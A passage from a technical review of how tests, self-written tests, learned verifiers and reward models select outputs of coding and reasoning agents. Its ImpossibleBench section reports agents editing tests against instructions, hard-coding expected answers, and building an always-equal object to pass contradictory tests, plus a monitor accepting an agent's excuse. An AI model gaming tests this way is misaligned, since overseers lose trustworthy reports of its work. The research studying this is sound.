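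Brown and colleagues counted any program that passed the tests as a solution, so their 56 percent includes any wrong patches that the tests accepted. They also reported that 11.3 percent of the issues in SWE-bench Lite had "flaky" tests, which can pass and fail the same patch on different runs. Two issues involved Python sets, which have no fixed order, and a patch that left the order to chance passed only on some runs. Repeated sampling gives such patches more chances to pass, although the overall results were similar without the flaky issues. In CodeContests, the tests rejected at least one known correct Python program for 35 of the 122 problems that had them, for example because the tests accepted only one output when the problem allowed several.

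### Tests written by the model itself

When nobody has supplied tests, the model can write them, but some of its tests will be wrong. If one test in twenty is wrong, a correct program will fail at least one of ten tests about 40 percent of the time. A rule that requires a program to pass every generated test therefore rejects many correct programs.

*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by looking for agreement between programs and tests. The same model first writes many programs for a problem and then, from a different prompt, many tests. The system runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. Each group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass. The system returns any program from the highest-scoring group.

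The paper illustrates this with the problem "return the square of a number". The programs and tests below are invented, but they follow the pattern of passes in that example:

| Program returns | square(1) = 1 | square(2) = 4 | square(0) = 0 | square(1) = 2 | square(3) = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n × n | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| n to the power of 2 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
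| n + n | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The first two programs pass the same three tests, so their group scores 2 × 3 = 6. The third program doubles the number instead of squaring it. It passes four tests, two of which are wrong in the same way, and scores 1 × 4 = 4. The score therefore selects a correct program, whereas counting passed tests alone would have selected the third.

The method assumes that wrong programs usually differ from one another. If the model had written the doubling program twice, its group would have scored 8 and won. In the experiments, group size sometimes helped the correct programs and sometimes the wrong ones. In one problem, the task was to check whether all numbers in a list were below a threshold. A group of 30 programs that mishandled numbers equal to the threshold passed 226 generated tests. A group of 61 correct programs passed only 218 but scored higher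 because it was larger. In another problem, the task was ambiguously worded as finding the sum of the "first index value, last index value" of a list. Four programs that added up the whole list passed 138 tests and beat three programs that added only the first and last values and passed 158.

Chen and colleagues graded the selected programs with the benchmarks' own human-written tests, which the model had not seen. On HumanEval, accuracy for OpenAI's code-davinci-002 rose from 47.0 percent for a random program to 65.8 percent. Since 92.1 percent of the problems had at least one correct program among 100, selection achieved about two fifths of the possible gain. On competition-level problems from APPS, a harder benchmark, selection raised accuracy only from 1.8 to 2.2 percent. With a weaker model, 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems had a correct program outside the winning group. The researchers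 attributed about 20 percent of these failures to causes such as ambiguous descriptions and missed corner cases, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the problem.

Better tests improved the results. CodeGen, an open model, scored 36.7 percent on HumanEval when its programs were selected using its own tests, and 47.7 percent when they were selected using tests from code-davinci-002. A team may therefore benefit from having a stronger model write the tests, even if a cheaper one writes the programs.

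Researchers still use the method. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) includes it as a baseline. In that paper, the model generated tests 100 times per problem on HumanEval+, but only 20 times on LiveCodeBench, a collection of newer competition problems, because writing tests for longer problems takes much more computation. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) reverses the idea by using agreement between programs and tests to discard bad tests.

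Requiring programs to pass more tests can make a filter worse. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on programs that passed every model-written test they were given. Requiring two tests instead of one raised the model's average score by 3 points, but requiring three or four lowered it again. The stricter filters had removed a disproportionate share of the harder problems, partly because weak generated tests rejected good programs.

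Improving the tests helped, although adding more of them did not. In one version, the test-writing model saw a candidate program and some earlier tests, and had to target edge cases those tests missed. This added 3 points over tests written from the problem description alone. Requiring tests that at least one of several candidates would fail added a further point. These scores measure the filter only indirectly, since a filter that drops hard problems can harm training even if every program it keeps is correct.

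### Retries guided by execution feedback

An agent can use the result of a failed attempt to guide the next one instead of starting over. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to programming. The agent writes a program and its own tests, then runs the program on them. If a test fails, the agent writes a short account of what went wrong and reads it before the next attempt. It usually keeps only the last one to three accounts so that they fit in its context. The process ends when a program passes the agent's own tests. The method solved 91 percent of the problems in HumanEval, compared with 80 percent for GPT-4, the previous best.

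Tests written by the agent itself also accepted some wrong programs. Shinn and colleagues reported a false-positive rate of 1.4 percent on HumanEval and 16.3 percent on MBPP, although the procedure was the same and both benchmarks consist of short Python functions. The agent's reflections cannot correct these errors, because it writes a reflection only after a program fails the tests.

Part of the benefit of any retry loop comes from having another try. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, Shinn and colleagues tried to separate this from the benefit of feedback. A simple rule replaced the tests, restarting the agent if it kept repeating an action with the same result or had taken more than 30 actions. One version of the agent reflected on its failure before restarting and the other did not. The version without reflection stopped improving after six or seven trials, while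 the reflecting version completed 130 of the 134 tasks within 12. Feedback can thus raise the chance of success on the next attempt, which the formulas for independent draws treat as fixed.

*TDD-Agent* (2026) lets the agent revise the tests as well as the program. The agent writes the tests first, then the program, and runs them together. After a failure, it is prompted to find the cause, which may lie in either one. After a pass, it is prompted to consider adding or strengthening tests, and it stops only when it is confident in the program. Revising the tests lets the agent recover from a faulty one, and strengthening them addresses the false acceptances that ended Reflexion's loop too early. But the agent can also weaken a correct test until a wrong program passes.

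### Selecting with a few tests and grading with many

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan used the two-standard design to measure false acceptances by human-written tests. Their checker was the original test set of HumanEval or MBPP, and their judge was the extended test set of HumanEval+ or MBPP+, which adds many test cases to the same problems. A program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones counted as a false acceptance. For each model, the researchers collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem. They collected 1,000 per HumanEval problem from Command Light, a weak Cohere model that often produced no passing program.

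Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests. The relationship was close to a straight line across several model families, from small open models to GPT-4o. For some of the weaker models, even the programs that passed the tests were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o. Resampling cannot raise accuracy above that of the passing programs, so these models could not match GPT-4o however many programs they wrote.

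Lower base accuracy alone would produce some of this pattern. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models also understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that happen to pass a limited set of tests. Weak tests on particular problems accounted for much of the effect. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of the 321 MBPP problems in the analysis, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong. The gap between weak and strong models was wider on these problems.

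The researchers looked closely at ten randomly chosen wrong programs that had passed the original tests. Most contained logical errors or mishandled unusual inputs:

| Task | What the accepted program did wrong | Why the original tests missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Return the positive numbers in a list | Cut off the decimals, so that 2.5 became 2 | They used only whole numbers |
| Sort number words such as "three one three" | Dropped repeated words | No test exposed the missing repeats |
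| Subtract the first odd number in a list from the first even one | Returned 5 where the answer was −5 | No test exposed the missing minus sign |
| Write out the numbers from 0 to n | Took too long when n was large | The tested values were small |

A careful reader of the first program might notice the unnecessary conversion to whole numbers, but the original tests could not reveal it, no matter how many times they were run.

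Wrong programs that passed were also harder to read. In a separate experiment, Stroebl and colleagues asked models to follow one style rule at a time, such as a naming convention, a limit on line length or a comment on every line. For every model and every rule, programs that passed only the original tests followed the rule less often than programs that passed both sets. Untidy code makes the remaining bug harder to find for a team that relies on human review after the tests.

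To find how many attempts were worthwhile, the researchers used the scoring described earlier, which penalizes wrong programs that pass the tests. For each model, they shuffled its 200 programs per problem 1,000 times and calculated the average score for every limit on attempts. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown, even though the score did not penalize computation. GPT-4o gained little from further attempts at any penalty, because it either solved a problem quickly or hardly ever solved it.

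When the penalty was low, the best limit on attempts varied more between models. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply with the number of attempts. For the Code Llama and Command families it rose much more gradually, so many more attempts were worthwhile. Stroebl and colleagues could not find an intuitive reason for this difference. A limit that works for one model therefore can't be assumed to work for another, even on the same problems with the same tests.

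### Faults in the stricter tests

The extended tests are more accurate than the original ones, but they also contain errors. The maintainers of MBPP+ had already removed 21 broken tasks. Stroebl and colleagues excluded another 28 on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model had written it. This was usually due to a bug in how the extended tests compared very large numbers. They also dropped 29 more MBPP tasks and 14 HumanEval tasks because some programs passed the added tests but failed the original ones, which should not happen if both sets test the same task. Dropping these last two groups did not significantly change the results.

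Less obvious faults could remain. If the extended tests wrongly failed half of the correct programs for a task, the task would have stayed in the analysis, and the experiment would have counted those programs as false acceptances. In one HumanEval task, some programs stopped with an error message when given an empty list, while the extended tests expected an empty list in return, and the task description did not make clear which was right. Conversely, any bug that both sets of tests missed made the checker look better than it was. The measured rates could therefore be too high or too low. The comparison between models is probably more reliable because the same tests checked every model's programs, although the researchers had not checked whether ambiguous tasks affect weak and strong models equally.

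The design also leaves out false rejections. Stroebl and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it passed both sets of tests, so the original tests could not reject a correct one. Real tests sometimes reject correct programs, as the 35 faulty CodeContests problems show, and model-written tests are likely to do so more often. The researchers left the effect of model-written tests as an open question.

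The exact numbers from these experiments are a poor guide to present-day agents. HumanEval and MBPP ask for single short functions, and the strongest model tested was GPT-4o, from 2024. Some models may also have seen the problems during training, which the researchers did not investigate. The method of grading accepted work with tests that were not used to select it should still carry over. A team can apply it to its own agent, and the resulting error rate will be more informative than one from an old benchmark.

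### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) counts false acceptances without a stricter judge. It alters the tests so that a program can pass only by violating the task description, which makes every pass a false acceptance. For example, the task might be to write a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime.

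The researchers made two altered versions of each of 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 issues from SWE-bench Verified. In the "one-off" version, they changed the expected result of one test. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added a copy with a different expected result, so that the tests contradicted each other as well as the task. For the SWE-bench issues, they checked that the altered tests rejected both the original correct patch and an empty patch, and removed the 3 to 9 percent of altered tasks that failed.

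The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on failures. Their instructions were not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task. On one-off software issues, GPT-5 still passed 76 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 54 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 48 percent and OpenAI's o3 39 percent. On conflicting software issues, GPT-5 passed 54 percent of the time, Opus 4.1 50 percent and o3 49 percent. The agents passed far fewer of the short LiveCodeBench problems, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9 percent of the one-off version.

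Claude models mostly edited the tests despite the instruction. OpenAI's models also wrote programs that detected a test and returned the expected answer, or that counted calls to a function and changed its answer on the second call. In one case, GPT-5 created an object that compared as equal to any text, so two contradictory tests both passed.

In the experiment by Stroebl and colleagues, weaker models had more wrong programs among those that passed, and the errors were concentrated on hard problems. In *ImpossibleBench*, by contrast, more capable models generally passed more of the impossible tasks, although the newer Claude models passed fewer than Sonnet 3.7. Agents also passed more often when the original version of a task was easy. This is probably because its agents could see the tests and work toward passing them, and a more skilled programmer is better at making a test pass by whatever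 means. A stronger model may therefore make fewer ordinary mistakes but produce more programs that satisfy a faulty test it can see.

The pass rates do not estimate how often tests accept wrong work in practice, because few real tasks come with tests that contradict them. Not all of these passes were accidental errors, since many agents broke an explicit instruction. The behavior also occurred on the original tasks, where most of the suspicious passes that the researchers examined were exploits. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls SWE-bench Verified increasingly contaminated, which is a problem for its use as a source of tasks.

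Averaged over the models, letting agents submit several times with feedback, instead of once, raised the pass rate from 80 to 83 percent on the original software issues and from 33 to 38 percent on the conflicting version. An agent may turn to a shortcut after several honest attempts fail, whereas in independent resampling each new candidate starts without knowledge of earlier failures.

Giving the agents an explicit way to stop reduced this problem for some models. When agents could end the task by requesting human help, GPT-5's pass rate on conflicting software issues fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The wording of the instructions also affected pass rates. On conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 passed 92 percent of the time under a loose prompt and 1 percent under one that told it to stop when it found a flawed test.

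When the researchers hid the tests, passes on the impossible tasks fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Performance on the original tasks recovered when agents could read the tests but not change them. Read-only access stopped the edits that accounted for most of Opus 4.1's passes, but an agent could still write a program to fit the tests it had read. Zhong and colleagues recommend hiding the tests or making them read-only where possible. For resampling, a team could let the agent read some tests and use hidden ones to decide which candidate to accept.

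A monitor that reads the agent's work can catch some of what the tests let through. As monitors, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 detected 86 to 89 percent of the passes on impossible LiveCodeBench problems. On the longer software issues, Sonnet 4 caught only 42 to 50 percent and Opus 4 57 to 65 percent. In one issue, the task was to fix a database connector that still used outdated option names, but an altered test required the outdated name to take priority. The agent gave it priority and explained that this preserved "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted the explanation.

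## Experiments with learned verifiers and reward models

Many tasks, such as writing a mathematical argument or an apology to a customer, have no tests, so a learned verifier has to judge the candidates. The verifier learns what good work looks like from a limited set of examples, so its scores are most reliable for candidates that resemble those examples. Selecting the highest-scoring of many candidates tends to favor unusual ones, whose scores are least reliable.

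### Training a verifier on solutions with known answers

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) collected the 8,500 problems of GSM8K and trained a verifier for them. In one problem, Brad and Jeff divide 100 dollars so that Jeff gets four times as much as Brad, and the solver has to find Jeff's share.

The researchers first trained a GPT-3 model briefly on solutions written by people. This model, the generator, then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. A solution counted as correct if its final answer matched the known one. A second model, the verifier, learned from these labels to estimate the chance that a given solution was correct. For a new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked the one it rated most likely to be correct.

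Some labels were wrong because a solution could reach the right answer by faulty reasoning and still count as correct. After more than a few passes through the training problems, the generator's solutions became too similar, and a sample of 100 was less likely to include a correct one.

With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that wrote one solution per problem. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that the verifier improved performance about as much as making the model 30 times larger. When trained on few problems, the verifier did not help, probably because it memorized the answers instead of learning to recognize sound reasoning. Pairing a large generator with a small verifier worked much better than the reverse. The researchers suspected that their verifiers often relied on fairly crude cues.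 On the problem about Jeff and Brad, the 6-billion-parameter verifier chose a solution that gave Jeff 400 dollars.

Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose until the generator wrote about 400 solutions per problem, then started to fall. They attribute the fall to solutions that fool the verifier, which the generator is more likely to produce when it writes more solutions. Since every answer was either right or wrong, the fall means that the verifier's ROC curve was not concave on at least some problems.

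Letting the top-scoring solutions vote on the final answer worked better than taking the highest-scoring one. With 100 solutions, a vote among the top three to five worked best, and with 3,200 solutions, a vote among about the top 30 did. In a vote, a wrong solution with a very high score wins only if other high-scoring solutions reach the same wrong answer.

A verifier can also score each step of a solution, which lets it locate the first mistake and reject a right answer reached by faulty reasoning, but someone has to label the individual steps to train it. Cobbe and colleagues trained their main verifier to give a score after every token (a word or part of a word), using labels that depended only on the final answer. It learned more slowly than a verifier that scored only complete solutions, but it ended up more accurate and was less prone to memorizing answers.

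### Learning from comparisons

Most work has no answer key, so developers usually train reward models on comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey, explain that people often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. The usual model of such judgments, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each answer a hidden score r and assumes that

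chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the probability that people prefer A is 73 percent, and with a two-point lead it is 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make people's recorded choices as likely as possible. Only differences between scores affect these probabilities, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change them. The scores can therefore rank the answers to a question, but they cannot show whether the best answer is good enough to use.

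### A large reward model in place of people

Researchers studying overoptimization need to know the true quality of the selected answers at many values of n, and asking people to judge them all would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth.

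The gold model compared pairs of answers to general instructions, and always preferred the answer it scored higher. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers kept 10 percent for validation. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from the rest. The researchers then ran best-of-n with a small model as the checker and used the gold model to grade the selected answers. The following answers are to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a 12-million-parameter model as the checker:

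| n | Selected answer | Small model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-n found the right answer, a sponge, by n = 10, but at larger n it selected wrong answers that the small model scored higher. The gold score moves up and down irregularly on a single question, but averaged over many questions it rises smoothly to a peak and then falls, while the small model's score keeps rising.

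### The divergence formula and the fitted curve

Gao and colleagues measured how hard best-of-n selects by how far it moves the output away from that of the original model. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer that best-of-n returns, take the chance of returning it, divide by the chance that the original model writes it in one draw, and take the logarithm of the ratio. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. For best-of-n it is

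log n − (n − 1)/n,

where log is the natural logarithm.

The formula follows from how best-of-n selects an answer. Suppose an answer scores higher than a share u of everything the model could write. It beats the other n − 1 candidates with probability uⁿ⁻¹, and any of the n draws could produce it, so selection multiplies its probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of this factor is log n + (n − 1) log u. Among the winners of best-of-n, log u averages −1/n, so the logarithm averages log n − (n − 1)/n, which is the formula. The derivation assumes that no two answers have the same score.

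The divergence grows slowly. It is 1.4 for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. If d is its square root, the average gold score followed the curve

true score = d(α − βd),

where α and β are positive numbers fitted to the data. The true score is zero for a single draw, and one unit is the standard deviation of the gold scores. The α term describes the early gain and the β term the later loss. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000 and then confirmed that it also predicted results for n up to 60,000.

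To find the peak, set the slope of the curve, α − 2βd, to zero. The peak is therefore at d = α/2β, and its height is α²/4β. For example, take the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25. The peak is at d = 2, which is a divergence of 4 and corresponds to n = 147:

| n | Divergence | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
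| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve is fairly flat near its peak, so a team that drew 1,000 candidates instead of 147 would waste computation but lose little quality. Drawing 60,000 candidates would give about the same quality as drawing four.

### How model size and data moved the peak

Larger reward models gave higher gold scores, and β fell smoothly as the models grew. In the example, halving β would double the height of the peak and move it from n = 147 to n = 24 million, far outside the range in which Gao and colleagues tested the formula. The shift is this large because the divergence grows only logarithmically with n. Even a moderate improvement in a reward model can therefore greatly increase the number of candidates a team can safely draw.

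The size of the model that wrote the answers mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, because its answers were better to begin with, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same divergence, and so at almost the same n. By contrast, Stroebl and colleagues found that for programs, the best limit on attempts often depended on the model.

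Training on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times in training brought no improvement, while using 8,000 different ones helped substantially. Above about 2,000 comparisons, larger reward models generally improved faster with more data. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

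*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied this question with newer models. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the smaller reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion. The researchers varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest average gold score for any n up to 8,192. This peak rose roughly in line with the square root of log M. By that formula, about half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons came from the first 10,000. For the smallest reward model, log M itself fit the results almost equally well, so the exact form is uncertain. Under either formula, each further gain of the same size takes many more comparisons than the last.

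Aouad and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the gain from any selection method that learns from M comparisons:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of true scores, K is the divergence, and p is the chance that an answer from the comparisons would also be a possible answer to the new question. When n is small, K sets the limit, which stops rising once K exceeds the other term. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, this happens at about n = 545, and with 200,000 comparisons at about n = 1,090. These values are only a rough guide because the derivation assumes that true scores are normally distributed and independent across answers. They still suggest that a team should increase n only as it collects more comparisons.

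### Why selection finds a reward model's errors

Gao and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a reward model's errors can spoil selection. The milder one is random noise. Suppose each score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. The selected answer then gains, on average, half a point of true quality for every extra point of score. More selection therefore still helps, but true quality improves by less than the score.

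True quality falls only if the reward model's errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring answers. Gao and colleagues expect this when best-of-n selects answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may have learned to prefer length. Best-of-n with a large n would then pick extremely long answers, for which extra length no longer improves quality.

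Even when a reward model is very accurate on average, choosing the highest-scoring candidate can select a bad answer more often as the number of candidates grows. Suppose the model scores every answer correctly except for one bad answer, which the agent writes once in 10,000 attempts and which gets the highest score of all. That answer is selected whenever it appears, which happens in about 1 percent of searches with 100 candidates and about 63 percent of searches with 10,000.

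Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turned this into a general bound. Let true quality range from 0 to 1, and let ε be the square root of the reward model's average squared error on the original model's answers. Compare best-of-n with a better model that the team would like to match. Leaving out constants, the shortfall is at most

C · log(1/ε) / n + ε√n.

C measures how rarely the original model writes the answers that the better one gives. If the better model gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the original model does, C is 1/π, where π is the original model's accuracy. An accuracy of 30 percent gives a C of about 3.3. Huang and colleagues call C "coverage", but it is not the same as pass@k.

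As n grows, the first term shrinks because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer, but the second grows because the batch is also more likely to contain an overrated one. The best n balances the two. Even at this n, the shortfall of best-of-n can be on the order of ε^(2/3), while the best possible method can reduce it to the order of ε. For ε = 0.001, again leaving out constants, that is 0.01 compared with 0.001. These results are for the worst case, and Huang and colleagues note that their measure of error may make the results pessimistic.

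### Selecting less aggressively

In best-of-n, n determines both how many good candidates the team is likely to find and how strictly it selects among them. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a method named InferenceTimePessimism. It computes a cutoff from the scores of a batch of candidates and never selects a candidate that scores below it. Above the cutoff, a candidate's chance of selection is proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. A setting β, unrelated to the β in the fitted curve, controls how strict the selection is. If β is fixed, drawing more candidates brings the procedure closer to the intended probabilities without making it stricter.

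Soft best-of-n is another option. It gives every candidate a chance of selection proportional to e^(λ × score). If λ is 0, the choice is random, and as λ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. The table applies these rules to the shop's four patches from the earlier example, treating them as representative of everything the agent might write:

| Patch | Verifier's score | Correct? | Best-of-4 | Soft best-of-4, λ = 10 | InferenceTimePessimism, β = 0.1 |
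|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | No | 0% | Under 1% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.91 | No | 100% | 67% | 59% |
| 3 | 0.84 | Yes | 0% | 33% | 41% |
| 4 | 0.40 | No | 0% | Under 1% | 0% |

Both softer rules can still select the correct patch, because they treat its slightly lower score as weak evidence against it. But if patch 2 had been the correct one, they would have missed it at least a third of the time.

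In Huang and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy leveled off. Threshold resampling offers similar protection against this decline when the threshold is fixed, because allowing more draws does not raise it.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) propose HedgeTune, a procedure for choosing how strict the selection should be. It uses a sample of answers that have both a reward-model score and a true grade to estimate how average true quality changes with n or λ, and looks for the setting at which quality stops rising. The true grades could come from a stronger model that is too expensive to use on every candidate.

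Searching for the n at which average true quality peaks works best if there is only one peak. For best-of-n, average true quality is guaranteed to change direction at most once as n grows if it changes direction at most once as the reward model's score rises. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that average true quality changes direction at most once as selection becomes stricter, whatever the true reward, but this is too general. Suppose the only good answers are those between the 70th and 80th percentiles of the reward model's scores and those in the top 0.1 percent. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 10 percent of the time for n = 1, 17 percent for n = 4, 3 percent for n = 20 and 63 percent for n = 1,000. A team that finds a peak should therefore check larger values of n if its budget allows.

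Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the relation between score and true quality among the top-scoring answers. Even when they reversed it for only the top 5 percent, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50. They also trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Tuning n or λ avoided the decline in true reward. When a small reward model disagreed with the larger one throughout, the best λ was 0, which means ignoring the scores and picking at random.

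### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

A different remedy lowers the scores of answers for which the reward model is likely to be unreliable. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, call their version "caution". They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer, using ordinary answers from the model that writes the candidates. The network predicts well for answers like those it has seen and badly for unusual ones. Its prediction error therefore serves as a measure of unfamiliarity, and the method subtracts a multiple of it from the reward model's score:

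adjusted score = reward model's score − λ × prediction error.

Training the network requires only questions and sampled answers, without any labels of right and wrong.

Yu and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and an open reward model called OASST. They trained the prediction network only on GSM8K, but also applied it to MATH-500 and to BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. For each selection rule, the table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512:

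| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Familiarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty reduced the decline on all three sets. On MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, however, the best rule was to pick the most familiar answer without using the reward model's score. The score made selection worse on those questions, and the penalty helped mainly by reducing the score's influence. Combining the score and the penalty beat using either alone only on GSM8K.

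The penalty worked about equally well over a range of strengths. In a separate set of runs on GSM8K, accuracy at n = 512 was 71 percent without the penalty and 80 to 81 percent when the unfamiliarity measure made up 60 to 100 percent of the combined score. However, the method cannot distinguish an unusual mistake from an unusual but correct solution. It also does not protect against a mistake the agent makes often, since that mistake looks familiar.

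Yu and colleagues criticize InferenceTimePessimism as too conservative because it limits how far selection can depart from the original model's answers, even when the reward model scores them correctly. Their own method penalizes answers individually, so it can spare a high-scoring answer if the reward model's representation of it looks normal.

### Average quality or win rate

Whether teams need these alternatives depends partly on how they measure success. Huang and colleagues judge a method by the average true quality of the answers it returns, and find that best-of-n can fall well short of the best possible result. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) instead uses win rate, the chance that the selected answer is better than a single answer from the original model, counting ties as half a win. It proves that best-of-n with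 a well-chosen n is optimal by this measure, and that InferenceTimePessimism can do arbitrarily worse than a method the paper proposes. Block is an author of both papers, which reach different conclusions because they start from different assumptions.

Sriraman and Block prefer win rate partly because developers rarely observe a number for true quality outside tasks with a right answer. Developers instead learn which of two answers somebody prefers, and they train and evaluate reward models on such comparisons. A numerical true reward may therefore not exist in any meaningful sense. Sriraman and Block also object to measuring a reward model's accuracy by squared error, because doubling all of its scores would change the error but not the answers that best-of-n selects. They instead measure how often the reward model ranks two typical answers differently from the true ranking. They add that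 in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, well-tuned best-of-n mostly gave better results than InferenceTimePessimism or needed fewer samples. Huang and colleagues report several cases in which their method reached the higher peak.

The argument for average quality is that win rate ignores the size of a mistake. Suppose an ordinary answer is worth 90 points. Method A returns an answer worth 91 points 95 percent of the time and a disastrous answer worth 0 the rest of the time. Method B returns an answer worth 92 points 60 percent of the time and an ordinary one otherwise:

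| Method | Win rate | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 86.5 |
| B | 80% | 91.2 |

A has the better win rate, but its answers are worse on average than if the team had not selected at all. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a reward model can be accurate on comparisons and still give no guarantee about average quality. True quality can also be an observable fact, and Huang and colleagues give the examples of passing a set of unit tests or a proof checker. Win rate seems reasonable for choosing among chat answers that are all acceptable. For an agent that can delete a customer's data, average quality is the safer measure if someone can put a value on the damage.

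When each result is either right or wrong, the dispute largely disappears. If the original model is right with probability q and the selected answer with probability p, the win rate is 1/2 + (p − q)/2, so whatever raises accuracy also raises the win rate. According to both papers, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is essentially optimal in that case. Both also find that it fails if n is too large, whichever measure a team uses. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a variant that penalizes making any answer much more likely than it was in the original model. Choosing n well requires some knowledge of true quality, and Huang and colleagues warn that finding the right n for each question may be impossible.

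### What a simulated truth leaves out

A gold model lets researchers grade millions of answers and change one factor at a time, such as the size of the reward model or the number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues could hardly have followed the curve to n = 60,000 with human judges. Their experiment is good evidence that when a reward model trained on another judge's preferences selects answers, their true quality rises and then falls as selection gets stronger, and that larger reward models and more data help.

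But the gold model is not always right. On the riddle, it scored the pothole above the sponge, so by its grades the longest search found the best answer. Its errors may also resemble those of the smaller models, which have the same GPT-3 architecture. If both overrate long answers, selecting long answers raises both scores without a improvement that a user would see. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to real settings. In practice, quality could therefore peak earlier than the experiment suggests.

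Human judgments can be misleading too. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand, trained with human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. Experiments that use a simulated ground truth don't capture this gap between what people approve of and what they want. Aouad and colleagues likewise leave tests with human preferences to future work.

Cobbe and colleagues and Yu and colleagues graded against answer keys instead of a gold model and still found that accuracy fell when n was large, so overoptimization is not just an artifact of simulation. But they used short problems, for which hundreds of attempts take little compute. For a software agent, each candidate may be a long run, and few teams would do 400 runs on one bug. With ten runs or fewer, a team is less likely to reach the point where quality falls, and should worry more about how often the verifier scores a wrong patch above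 a correct one in a small batch. That rate cannot be determined from the values of α and β measured on chat answers.

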